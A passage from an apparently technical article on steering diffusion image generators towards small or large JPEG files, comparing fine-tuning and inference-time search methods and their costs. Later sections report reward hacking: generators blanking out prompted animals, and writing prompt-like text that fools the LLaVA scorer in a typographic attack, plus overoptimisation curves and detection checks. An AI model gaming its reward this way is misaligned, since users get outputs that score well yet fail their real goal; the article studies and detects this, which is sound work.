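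After 800 iterations, the program replaces the frozen copy with the current generator and starts the next step. For the larger pictures it does this 20 times, with 32 images per iteration. This takes 512,000 reward queries, about ten times as many as in DDPO's experiment. But each rewarded image needs one network evaluation instead of 50 denoising steps, and the training ran on a single A100 GPU.

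Hwang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 images, and on ImageNet at 256 × 256. They compared it with other methods that they had adapted to one-step generators. Fine-tuning on the best image trains the generator to reproduce the image with the smallest file in each group, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) contrasts the best image with the worst. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the generated images are from real ones, and lower is better.

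| Method | CIFAR-10 reward | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet reward | ImageNet FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −1.30 | 2.9 | −30.98 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the best image | −0.89 | 163.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| RWR | −0.86 | 175.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DPO | −1.28 | 60.3 | −18.01 | 45.2 |
| Hwang and colleagues | −0.95 | 161.9 | −19.20 | 38.9 |

RWR and fine-tuning on the best image produced smaller files than the new method on CIFAR-10, and DPO did so on ImageNet. For small files, the table therefore does not support the abstract's claim of better reward alignment than the baselines. However, the new method's ImageNet pictures stayed closer to real ones and kept a higher aesthetic score, 4.55 compared with 4.32 for DPO.

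The CIFAR-10 figures also need care because a typical JPEG header takes up about 0.6 kB, which no generator can reduce. Shrinking the average file from 1.30 to 0.95 kB therefore removes about half of the data that depends on the picture, and an FID above 160 suggests that much of the content was lost too.

The method did better at making files larger. On ImageNet it raised the average size from 30.98 to 46.68 kB, compared with 37.87 kB for DPO. On CIFAR-10, Hwang and colleagues also compare it with two methods for multi-step diffusion models. At an average of about 1.4 kB, its images had an FID of 9.3, while those of the other two methods had FIDs of 90 and 139. But the models had very different starting points. The multi-step model began at 1.10 kB with an FID of 29.9, so its images had grown by 0.30 kB, while those of Hwang and colleagues' one-step model had grown by only 0.13 kB. When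 the one-step model's images had grown by 0.33 kB, their FID was 57, which is still better than the other methods' but by a much smaller margin.

Neither generator in these experiments uses text prompts. It is an open question whether the approach also works for text-to-image models, and Hwang and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study.

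## Optimising one image at a time with the model left unchanged

Fine-tuning takes hours before it produces the first small file, so someone who needs only a few pictures may do better to keep the weights fixed and optimise each picture individually.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N, which keeps the smallest of N generated images, works with any generator and any reward.

If a share p of the base model's images is good enough, the chance that at least one of N images is good enough is

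$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

For a 95% chance of getting at least one good enough image, the number of images generated, N, has to be about 3/p, where p is the probability that any one image is good enough. That means 300 images if p is one in a hundred, and 30,000 if it is one in ten thousand. Tang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 2 seconds per image on an A800 GPU, so 30,000 images would take almost 17 hours.

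Very small files are rare. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured the sizes of files that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced for prompts naming animals. Half were larger than 101.4 kB and a tenth were smaller than 78.6 kB. A bell curve fitted to these two figures has a standard deviation of 17.8 kB and predicts the following results.

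| Images generated | 1 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the smallest file | 101 kB | 69 kB | 58 kB | 45 kB | 34 kB |

The first 20 images save 32 kB, but going from 1,000 images to 10,000 saves only another 11 kB.

Li and colleagues measured 71.2 kB for best-of-N, close to the prediction for 20 images. For larger N, the bell curve probably predicts files that are too small, because some of the spread comes from differences between animals, and best-of-N can't change the animal in the prompt. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025) generated 240 random images for each of 200 more varied prompts. The smallest file for each prompt averaged 66.9 kB, while the bell curve predicts about 52 kB.

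Best-of-N limits how far the results can move from the base model. It can't make any picture more than N times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is at most ln N, or 3.0 for N = 20. But the selected pictures can still lose their content. In the invented example of the dog pictures, where 1% are almost blank, best-of-100 returns an almost blank picture 63% of the time.

### Choosing among candidates at every denoising step

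Best-of-N finishes every image, even if a detailed background is already visible halfway through. Soft value-based decoding (SVDD), which Li and colleagues introduced, makes its choices earlier, with much the same search that Lee and colleagues later used in DAV. At each denoising step, the program draws M candidates for the next noisy image and continues from one of them, which it picks with probability proportional to $e^{v/\alpha}$. Here v is the candidate's soft value, a measure of how good a finished image it will lead to:

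$$v_{t-1}(x) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}\big[\,e^{\,r(x_0)/\alpha}\ \big|\ x_{t-1} = x\,\big].$$

The average is over all the finished images the base model could make from x. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to end up as a 60 kB file or a 100 kB file. The average reward is −80, but with α = 10 kB the soft value is about −67, which is closer to the better outcome because the later steps will also favour small files. With exact soft values and enough candidates, the finished images follow the ideal distribution $p^\star$ of the KL-penalised objective.

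The exact soft value is unknown, and Li and colleagues estimate it in two ways.

- SVDD-PM (for posterior mean) uses the file size of the finished picture that the network predicts from the candidate, as DAV does. This needs no training, but with 20 candidates at each of 50 steps it takes 1,000 reward queries per image.
- SVDD-MC (for Monte Carlo) first generates a set of images with the base model and trains a second network to predict the final file size from the noisy image at any step. After that, generating an image requires no reward queries, which is useful if the reward comes from a slow simulator.

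Neither version needs a derivative, because the program only compares the candidates' estimated values. The candidates must differ, so the sampler has to add random noise at each step.

Li and colleagues set α to zero in their experiments, so the program always continued from the candidate with the highest estimate. They used 20 candidates and gave best-of-N about the same computing time.

| Method | Median file size | A tenth of the files are smaller than |
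|---|---|---|
| Base model | 101.4 kB | 78.6 kB |
| Best-of-N | 71.2 kB | 57.3 kB |
| Particle method | 59.7 kB | 49.9 kB |
| SVDD-MC | 54.3 kB | 40.4 kB |
| SVDD-PM | 51.1 kB | 38.8 kB |

Another tested method follows the gradient of a learned, differentiable substitute for the reward. Its reported median file size is 60.1 kB, and its reported 10th percentile is 61.2 kB. The 10th percentile can't be higher than the median, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

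A simplified calculation shows why choosing at every step can work so well. If file size were the sum of 50 independent contributions, one from each denoising step, keeping the best of 20 finished images would lower it by about 1.9 standard deviations. Keeping the best of 20 contributions at every step would lower it by about 13, with roughly the same number of network evaluations. SVDD-PM lowered it by 2.8 standard deviations. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because 13 standard deviations is more than the size of the whole file, but the gap also suggests that SVDD-PM's estimates are often poor.

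Even so, SVDD uses computation much more efficiently than best-of-N. To match SVDD-PM's median, best-of-N would need about 300 images under the bell-curve estimate, or several thousand with the narrower spread implied by Jajal and colleagues' random search. Generating them would take at least 15,000 network evaluations, compared with about 1,000 for SVDD-PM. But best-of-N might still need fewer reward queries, because it measures only one file per finished image.

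With M candidates, SVDD takes about M times as long as ordinary generation if it processes them one after another, or uses about M times the memory if it processes them in parallel. The benefit levels off as M grows, and Li and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 candidates. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning may work better when the user wants images very different from those of the base model.

The method also works with other black-box rewards. For one target protein, the median docking score of generated molecules (higher means stronger predicted binding) was 7.2 with the base model, 10.0 with best-of-N and 12.0 with SVDD-MC. Because SVDD doesn't use gradients, Li and colleagues could also apply it to models that generate DNA and RNA sequences, which are discrete.

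### Particle methods and evolutionary search

SVDD treats each image separately. Particle methods, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, generate a batch of images together and repeatedly replace the worst with copies of the best. After each step, the program gives every image a weight that depends on how much its estimated value has changed:

$$w = e^{(v_{t-1} - v_t)/\alpha}.$$

It then draws a new batch from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Suppose α is 10 kB and the estimated sizes of four images change by −10, 0, 0 and +10 kB. On average, the new batch contains 2.1 copies of the first image, 0.8 of each of the middle two and 0.3 of the last. The copies develop differently because the sampler adds new noise to each.

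The particle method reduced the median file size to 59.7 kB, which is better than best-of-N but worse than SVDD. Li and colleagues point out that it works best with large batches, which may not fit in memory with a large model. Repeated copying also makes the images alike. In a batch of 60 cat pictures that they optimised for the aesthetic score, most looked similar.

Evolutionary algorithms search over the starting noise using only the rewards of finished images, so they don't need access to the denoising steps. Jajal and colleagues tested several, including CoSyNE, a genetic algorithm that starts with 16 random noise arrays and generates an image from each. It selects as parents the arrays that produced small files. It then creates new arrays by taking each number from one of two parents and adding a small random change, and repeats the process.

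The way it combines the parents matters because the network was trained on noise with particular statistical properties. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers, and its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is nearly always close to 128. Averaging two independent arrays would reduce the length to about 91, which the network never encounters in normal use. Taking each number from one parent or the other keeps the length at about 128.

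SNES and PGPE are evolution strategies, which store the mean and spread of a distribution of noise arrays instead of a fixed population. They draw arrays from this distribution, measure the resulting files and shift the mean towards the better draws. This applies the score-function estimator to the starting noise instead of the model's weights. Jajal and colleagues also searched for a rotation of a single noise array, because rotating an array doesn't change its length.

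The table shows their results with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 200 varied prompts. Each method ran for 15 rounds of 16 images, apart from direct noise optimisation (DNO), which worked on a single image. Zero-order search is a simple form of hill climbing that tries small random changes to the best noise found so far.

| Method | Smallest file | Median of the best batch |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.9 kB | 105.4 kB |
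| Zero-order search | 53.3 kB | 62.8 kB |
| DNO | 94.6 kB | – |
| CoSyNE, noise | 39.5 kB | 44.8 kB |
| CoSyNE, rotation | 38.7 kB | 42.3 kB |
| SNES, noise | 71.3 kB | 78.0 kB |
| SNES, rotation | 57.8 kB | 66.1 kB |
| PGPE, noise | 88.3 kB | 97.0 kB |
| PGPE, rotation | 18.3 kB | 20.2 kB |

PGPE with rotation produced by far the smallest files, but many of its images ignored the prompt. CoSyNE has the best of the other results, and it needed only 240 reward queries per prompt. (Its figures are not directly comparable with those for SVDD, because the prompts were different.)

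CoSyNE's lead may depend on the runs being short. When Jajal and colleagues ran the search for 50 rounds with a reward that predicts human preferences, CoSyNE's images became more alike and its progress slowed, while SNES kept more variety and continued to improve. On a version of the generator PixArt-α that needs only a few denoising steps, evolutionary search barely improved on random search. They also found that DNO overtakes the evolutionary methods if it has enough time, so its result in the table reflects a very short run.

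### Estimating a gradient from random changes

In DNO, Tang and colleagues use gradient steps to optimise both the starting noise and the noise added at each of the 50 sampling steps. Together these are about 836,000 numbers for one picture. This search space is much larger than the starting noise alone, but it gives finer control over the image, and the reward rose faster in their tests.

For file size, the gradient has to come from measurements. The standard approach is zeroth-order estimation, which makes q small random changes to the noise and measures their effects:

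$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{r(M_\theta(z+\mu\xi_i)) - r(M_\theta(z))}{\mu}\;\xi_i.$$

Each $\xi_i$ is an array of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and μ sets the size of the change. The estimate moves towards changes that shrink the file and away from those that enlarge it. For a smooth function with gradient g, a small change alters the value by about μ times $g \cdot \xi_i$, and the average of $(g\cdot\xi)\,\xi$ is exactly g. File size changes in jumps, so μ must be large enough to cross some of them for the estimate to follow the overall trend.

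The gradient estimate becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. With q random changes to d numbers, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{q/d}$. With 16 changes to 836,000 numbers, it is 0.004, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. Many small steps still make progress on average, but slowly.

### Estimating only the missing part

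Zeroth-order estimation treats the generator and the encoder together as a black box, although only the reward's gradient, $\nabla_x r$, can't be computed directly. Backpropagation can supply the other factor in the chain rule, the derivative of the image with respect to the noise, $J = \partial x / \partial z$. Tang and colleagues therefore estimate only $\nabla_x r$ from measurements and compute the rest exactly. They tested two versions of this method, which they call a hybrid gradient.

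Hybrid-1 adds random noise directly to the finished picture and measures how the file size changes, but the generator wouldn't produce such a noisy picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its noise level, μ = 0.01, corresponds to 2.6 of the 255 brightness levels. At quality 95, the encoder would store much of that noise, so the measurements would apply to a grainier picture than the one the user wants to shrink.

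Hybrid-2 changes the noise z instead and generates a new picture $x_i$ from each changed version. It then combines the differences between these pictures and the current one:

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \big(r(x_i) - r(x)\big)\,(x_i - x), \qquad x_i = M_\theta(z+\mu\xi_i).$$

Suppose the current file is 100 kB and four neighbouring pictures take 98, 101, 95 and 102 kB. Each neighbour's difference from the current picture is weighted by the number of kilobytes it saves, which gives weights of 2, −1, 5 and −2. The estimate $\hat H$ therefore points mainly towards the third picture. The program then treats $\hat H$ as a constant and backpropagates it through the generator once to find how to change the noise.

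Tang and colleagues describe $\hat H$ as approximately proportional to $\nabla_x r$, but this isn't quite right in general. For small changes, $x_i - x$ is about $\mu J \xi_i$, so Hybrid-2 is approximately the zeroth-order estimate multiplied by $J^\top J$, apart from a constant factor. Multiplying by $J^\top J$ strengthens changes to the noise that affect the image a lot and weakens those that hardly affect it. On average the result still points in a direction that increases $r$, and this reweighting probably explains why so few samples are enough.

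They compared the three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using file size and the aesthetic score as rewards and ignoring the aesthetic score's gradient. To make each step take about the same time, they used 16 samples for zeroth-order search, 8 for Hybrid-1 and 4 for Hybrid-2. Hybrid-2 improved fastest on both rewards and ended with the best scores, while zeroth-order search was the slowest. Hybrid-1 did particularly badly on the aesthetic score, because the network that computes it works properly only with real images. The results are curves averaged over 1,000 random seeds, without final sizes in kilobytes. The comparison also left out the penalty on implausible noise that they use elsewhere.

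The published timings are for differentiable rewards only. DNO with the true gradient raised the average aesthetic score from 5.4 to 7.2 in three minutes per image and to 8.6 in about five. Best-of-N reached 6.5 in ten minutes. DNO is faster with fewer denoising steps, because each update runs the whole sampler. After one minute, the score was 6.8 with 20 steps and 5.8 with 50. Optimising file size would take longer, because estimating the gradient requires several extra images per update, and many more updates are needed than with the true gradient.

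### Correcting the direction during sampling

DNO generates the picture again for every update. *Steepest Guidance* instead adds a correction at each step of a single pass through the sampler. From the current noisy image, the program generates k possible finished pictures and measures their files. It then shifts the noisy image towards the pictures with small files. For a flow-matching model at noise level t, the paper's formulas simplify to

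$$g = \frac{2\lambda}{t}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x^{(i)})\,\big(x^{(i)} - \bar x\big),$$

where $x^{(i)}$ are the possible finished pictures, $\bar x$ is the average finished picture that the network predicts and λ sets the strength. The sampler adds g times the step size to the noisy image. Like Hybrid-2, this is a sum of image differences weighted by rewards, but it requires no backpropagation.

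Earlier methods tried to compute the correction that leads exactly to $p^\star$. That correction contains the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda r}$, and estimating the logarithm of an average from a few samples introduces a bias. For example, if $e^{\lambda r}$ is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the logarithm of the true average is ln 5, or 1.61, but estimates from single samples are either 0 or 2.20 and average 1.10. Steepest guidance uses the average of r instead, and the mean of even a few samples is an unbiased estimate of that.

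However, the images no longer follow $p^\star$. In a toy problem with two clusters of data, the method produced samples in the rewarded cluster, but their distribution had the wrong shape. A regularised version, which also pulls the samples towards the base model and adds more noise, came close to the ideal distribution. In practice, both versions are also somewhat biased, because they use a fast approximation to generate the possible finished images, which would take too long to generate exactly.

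*Steepest Guidance* compares its method with SVDD and with DOIT, a 2026 method that estimates the exact correction. The table gives the average file size, converted to kilobytes, of 32 images for the prompt about a golden-yellow lion. Steepest guidance used four possible finished pictures at each step.

| Model | No guidance | DOIT | SVDD | Steepest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 143.5 kB | 141.7 kB | 135.4 kB | 52.5 kB |
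| FLUX | 82.6 kB | 76.1 kB | 65.9 kB | 46.8 kB |

On a single prompt, Steepest guidance reduced the average file size by 63% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 43% with FLUX. SVDD reduced it by only 6% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this comparison, but by about 50% in the experiments by Li and colleagues. SVDD's performance depends on the number of candidates, and the prompts also differed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the two methods would rank if tuned equally well.

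### Improving the worst results

The average file size can be low even when a few files are very large, which is a problem for someone who has to keep every file below a limit. *Steepest Guidance* has a risk-averse variant that maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward of the worst-scoring fraction of the images. If the reward is minus the file size in kB and four files take 40, 50, 70 and 100 kB, the average reward is −65, but the CVaR for the worst half is −85.

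In the formula for the correction, the variant replaces each reward with

$$\frac{1}{a}\,\min\big(r(x) - q_a,\ 0\big),$$

where a is the share and $q_a$ is the reward that separates the worst share from the rest. With a = 0.5 and a threshold of −60, the four files get weights of 0, 0, −20 and −80. The guidance therefore ignores images that are already small enough and steers away from the largest ones. The program estimates the threshold from the whole batch, so it can't generate the images independently. In an image-generation test with a = 0.5, the variant achieved a better average for the worst half than maximising the overall average did.

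### What each image costs

The table compares the methods by how many reward queries they use. The last column gives the number of images at which the total reaches 50,000 queries, as many as Black and colleagues used to fine-tune a model with DDPO. The 100 updates for zeroth-order search and DNO and the 50 steps for steepest guidance are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Method and settings | Reward queries per image | Backpropagation | Memory | Images until fine-tuning needs fewer queries |
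|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 20 | No | As for ordinary generation | 2,500 |
| SVDD-PM, 20 candidates, 50 steps | 1,000 | No | Up to 20 times as much if parallel | 50 |
| Particle method, batch of 60, 50 steps | 50 | No | Must hold the whole batch | 1,000 |
| CoSyNE, 15 rounds of 16 | 240 | No | Depends on how many images run in parallel | 210 |
| Zeroth-order search, 16 samples, 100 updates | 1,700 | No | As for ordinary generation | 30 |
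| DNO with Hybrid-2, 4 samples, 100 updates | 500 | Yes | 15–20 GB with differentiable rewards | 100 |
| Steepest guidance, 4 pictures per step, 50 steps | 200 | No | Depends on how many pictures run in parallel | 250 |

The particle method's figure assumes that the user wants all 60 images. Someone who keeps only the best one pays for 3,000 queries.

DNO uses a lot of memory, mainly because of backpropagation. Jajal and colleagues found that it used 2.2 to 4.1 times as much GPU memory as the evolutionary methods, and that it ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU when optimising 16 images at once. DNO can optimise a single image on a high-end consumer graphics card.

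For JPEG, computing time matters more than the number of queries. If fine-tuning takes F seconds, a search takes s seconds per image and ordinary generation takes g seconds per image, fine-tuning takes less total time after F/(s − g) images. Tang and colleagues estimate that DDPO needs 56 GPU hours to reach an aesthetic score of 7.2, which DNO reaches in three minutes per image. At those speeds, fine-tuning takes less total time after about 1,100 images. A gradient-based fine-tuning method reaches 8.9 in 12 hours, while DNO reaches 8.6 in five minutes per image, so fine-tuning with that method takes less total time after about 145 images.

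For file size, the closest comparison combines figures from different papers and GPUs. SVDD with 20 candidates would take at least 40 seconds per image on the A800, and Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models for file size in 14.3 hours with DAV and 28.7 hours with DDPO. Fine-tuning would therefore take less total time than SVDD after around 1,400 to 2,700 images, or fewer if decoding and compressing all the candidates slows SVDD down. This assumes that the user keeps the same reward, since a new JPEG quality setting would mean fine-tuning again.

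## How the generator lowers the file size by destroying the content

Every method described so far can shrink a file by leaving out what the user asked for. The file-size reward does not depend on the prompt, so a blank picture always scores higher than a picture of a dog, even when the user asked for a dog.

### The size of a blank picture

A grey 512 × 512 picture, saved with chroma subsampling and the typical Huffman tables in the ISO/IEC standard, takes 4,096 bytes, excluding the header, as calculated above. The quality setting doesn't change this size, because a zero coefficient stays zero whatever the step size. The table shows how other choices affect the size.

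| Blank 512 × 512 picture | Bits | Bytes before the header |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 32,768 | 4,096 |
| Bright red, at quality 50 | 32,792 | 4,099 |
| Grey, without chroma subsampling | 57,344 | 7,168 |
| Grey, with Huffman codes computed for this picture | 12,288 | 1,536 |

Colour is almost free. The encoder stores the red once, in the first block of each channel, and after that every difference is zero.

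With a typical header, the grey picture takes about 4.7 kB, around 5% of the 101.4 kB median file size that Li and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on animal prompts. If the optimiser stops while the animal is still recognisable, the reward stays below its maximum.

### From missing backgrounds to missing animals

The generator removes content in a fairly predictable order. In Black and colleagues' experiments, it first removed the backgrounds and smoothed the remaining surfaces. With further training, it removed the animals too.

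A rough calculation suggests why the generator destroys the content. Suppose an animal covers 40% of a 101.4 kB picture and the detail is spread evenly. Replacing the background with a flat colour reduces the file to about 43 kB. Almost 39 kB more could be saved, but only from the animal, so the generator can raise the reward further only by simplifying first its fur and then its shape.

The base model probably also contributes to this order. Fine-tuning with sampled rewards can only reinforce what appears in the samples. Given the prompt "hedgehog", the base model sometimes produces a plain background but hardly ever an empty picture. Once training has made plain, smooth pictures common, even emptier ones start to appear.

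The pressure to remove content doesn't fade as the files get smaller, because DDPO divides each reward by the standard deviation for its prompt. Once the running statistics have caught up, four files of 10.0, 10.1, 10.1 and 10.2 kB get the same normalised rewards as the hedgehog files of 90, 100, 100 and 110 kB in the earlier example, so saving 100 bytes counts as much as saving 10 kB did.

On their project page, Black and colleagues report that on all their objectives, the model "eventually destroys any meaningful image content to maximize reward". This covers small files, large files and the aesthetic score. The evidence is sample pictures from Stable Diffusion in 2023, with no figure for how many reward queries it took. For the main results in their paper, they looked through the saved versions of each model by hand and chose pictures from the last one that had not begun to deteriorate,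 so readers who see only those results will underestimate the problem. An appendix shows pictures from after the collapse for the large-file task, but not for the small-file one.

Clark and colleagues don't report a collapse for their compressibility reward, and their pictures still show a clear subject in front of a plain background. But they trained for only 2,000 steps with four images each. A uniform picture in a suitable shade also gets the best possible score under their reward, because JPEG reproduces it without error, so longer training could well have led to collapse.

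Changing the optimiser doesn't remove the incentive to destroy content. Direct noise optimisation can also produce nearly blank pictures, and the search method with the smallest files in the comparison by Jajal and colleagues often produced images that didn't match the prompt.

### Rewarding large files

Rewarding large files leads to the opposite kind of picture, which is equally useless. Black and colleagues found that the model first added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produced only these.

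Noise takes many bits to store because it affects all 64 patterns in a block. If all 63 AC coefficients of a brightness block round to values between 16 and 31, each takes 10 bits with the typical codes, or 630 bits altogether. If they all round to zero, they take only 4 bits between them. Fur, grass and feathers are also detailed, but they rarely involve all the patterns this evenly.

Clark and colleagues' reversed reward had a similar effect. One of their overoptimised pictures shows an octopus with more than eight arms, so the model sometimes raised the reward by repeating parts of the subject before the subject disappeared.

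Minimising and maximising file size are opposite objectives, but neither leads to a good picture of an animal. Ordinary pictures have file sizes near the middle of the range, so optimising hard in either direction produces images that no longer resemble them.

### Incomplete metrics and fooled scorers

A different failure occurred when Black and colleagues trained a model to draw the right number of animals for prompts such as "six turtles". The reward again depended on how the vision-language model LLaVA described each picture. The generator learned to write words resembling the prompt in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

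LLaVA is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which text in a picture changes how a model interprets the rest of the picture. Presumably a few of the generator's samples happened to contain letters that resembled the prompt, those samples scored higher, and training made such letters more common.

With the turtle picture, the generator exploited an error in LLaVA's scoring. A perfect scorer would count eight turtles and give the picture a lower reward. The blank picture really is small, so a perfect measurement of its file size would give the same number of bytes as before. File size is an incomplete metric because, even when measured correctly, it leaves out most of what the user wants.

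Several other cases from the same experiments fit this distinction, though not always neatly.

- Clark and colleagues deliberately trained a generator to fool an image classifier. Given the prompt "mouse", it had to make pictures that the classifier would label "cat". The pictures kept the shape of a mouse and gained the texture of a cat.
- A rate proxy for JPEG can be fooled, because it only estimates the number of bits. Training on a proxy therefore risks both failures, since even a perfect estimate would favour a blank picture.
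- The aesthetic predictor is incomplete because it does not take the prompt into account. It can also be fooled, because it is a network trained on a limited set of human ratings.
- When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures of animals doing human activities, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons. LLaVA may find cartoons easier to recognise, or the base model may have learned that animals on bicycles are usually drawings. Only the first explanation involves a flaw in the scorer.

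Whether both failures count as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) equates reward hacking with overoptimising a misspecified objective, and defines overoptimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward (any measurable stand-in for what people want) lowers the true reward. Both the blank picture and the mislabelled turtles fit this definition. Clark and colleagues also use the term broadly, for any gap between the behaviour people want and the behaviour the reward encourages.

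The JPEG files really are small, so "hacking" is a slightly misleading word here because it usually suggests trickery. The broad term is acceptable as long as it doesn't obscure what needs fixing. Better training data might stop LLaVA from mistaking a written number for the number of animals in an image, but no improvement to the JPEG encoder would make file size measure whether the image shows a dog.

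### How the real goal rises and then falls

Optimising a proxy often helps at first. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained smaller proxy models to imitate a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell as the optimised model moved away from the base model. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

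$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $R$ is the change in the gold score and KL is the divergence from the base model. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, while the curve returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times further out. So whatever the constants, the whole improvement is gone by the time the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

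The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made the gold score predictable. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N both to raise the gold score and to lower it, but the relationship between the proxy score and the gold score was similar for the two methods. A KL penalty raised the proxy score that a model could reach at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score. Black and colleagues took this as a sign that such penalties may be no better than stopping early.

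The same formula fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to training directly on human preferences, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, but correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimisation.

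Nobody appears to have measured such a curve for JPEG size. The proxies of Gao and colleagues were imperfect copies of the gold model, so a larger proxy could be a better copy, whereas file size is exact and isn't an approximation of a judgement about dogs. The rise and fall can still occur, as the invented example of the three dog pictures shows. Suppose the user wants a dog on a plain background, and the optimiser reaches the ideal distribution for each value of the penalty strength α.

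| Penalty strength α | KL divergence | Average size | Dog on a plain background | Almost blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 95.6 kB | 9% | 1% |
| 100 kB | 0.01 | 93.2 kB | 12.7% | 2.1% |
| 20 kB | 0.92 | 66.7 kB | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 17.8 kB | 1.27 | 60.0 kB | 32.2% | 33.9% |
| 10 kB | 3.67 | 27.5 kB | 13.8% | 83.7% |

The average file size falls all the way down the table, but the share of useful pictures peaks at 32.2% across all penalty strengths. At that peak, almost blank pictures are already slightly more common than the ones the user wants. This can't be detected from the average file size of 60 kB, because a good picture is also exactly 60 kB.

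### Detecting the failure

File size can fall because the background is simpler or because an animal is missing, so detecting the failure requires a measurement that the optimiser did not use. Black and colleagues used such a measurement in a side experiment. They trained one model on four prompts using ImageReward, a network that predicts which pictures people prefer for a given prompt, and also scored its pictures with the aesthetic predictor. The aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to drop within 25,000 reward queries. The scores for "a green colored rabbit", "a dog and a cat" and "a dog on the moon" showed no comparable decline.

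They describe the problem as neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and their sample pictures still looked good after 20,000 queries. The results cover four prompts, and each point averages only 50 pictures per prompt, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The aesthetic predictor also does not use the prompt, so it can detect that the pictures are getting uglier but not that a wolf is missing.

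Lee and colleagues ran the reverse check for longer, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on the aesthetic score and measuring ImageReward separately. They also measured diversity with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look.

| DDPO training rounds | Aesthetic score (optimised) | ImageReward (not optimised) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
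| 100 | 6.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 6.44 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 6.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 6.84 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 6.82 | −0.44 | 0.44 |

Someone watching only the aesthetic score would keep training until about round 400, but ImageReward peaked near round 100 and was below its starting value by round 200. The last 100 rounds did the most damage without improving even the optimised score.

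Lee and colleagues use round 400 for their main comparison, which they treat as the last saved version before overoptimisation. But most of the decline in ImageReward from its peak to zero had already happened by then. Across three random seeds, ImageReward at that round averaged 0.27 with a standard deviation of 1.01, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good.

A held-out metric is only useful if it has different weaknesses from the reward. Clark and colleagues trained on one predictor of human preferences, HPSv2, and checked with another, PickScore. Both are versions of the same network, OpenCLIP-H, so they may share weaknesses. When they trained on PickScore instead, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.288, compared with 0.347 when they trained on HPSv2 directly. Less than a quarter of the gain carried over, which suggests that much of what a model learns from such a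 reward is specific to that scorer.

A second copy of the scorer doesn't help when the metric is incomplete, because another JPEG encoder would also compress the blank picture to a small file. The check has to measure what the reward leaves out, which for file size is mainly whether the picture still shows what the prompt describes.

Lee and colleagues used both kinds of check in DNA design. They trained two activity predictors on separate data, and used one as the reward and the other only for evaluation. DDPO did well on the second predictor, but the diversity of its sequences fell from 111.6 to 49.1. DDPO scored 0.129 on a separate classifier, which tests whether the cell could access the DNA, while their own method, DAV, scored 0.552. Lee and colleagues read DDPO's low score as a sign of overoptimisation, but the base model scored only 0.018, so DDPO had improved on this measure too,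 though by much less than DAV. The loss of diversity is clearer evidence of overoptimisation.

A drop in diversity can be an early warning with images as well. Clark and colleagues saw their methods improve the pictures at first and then settle on nearly identical ones with high aesthetic scores. The drop is harder to interpret when the reward is file size. Pictures with plain backgrounds naturally look more alike, so some loss of diversity is part of what the user asked for. When the reward favours large files, pixel-by-pixel distance can be badly misleading as a measure of diversity, because two pictures of pure noise differ almost everywhere.

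The 398 animals in the original JPEG experiment are all ImageNet categories, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier could easily test whether each picture still shows the right animal. Plotting the classifier's accuracy next to the average file size would show roughly when the animals begin to disappear. However, the experiment with the cat-textured mice found that one such classifier relies heavily on texture, so it might reject a smoothed hedgehog that a person would recognise.

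For that reason, looking at the pictures is still useful. Using the same prompts and starting noise throughout training makes gradual losses easier to see, and a viewer who doesn't know the prompt is less likely to mistake a brown smudge for a dog. The writing above the turtles raised the reward, but a person would have noticed it immediately.

### What counts as content

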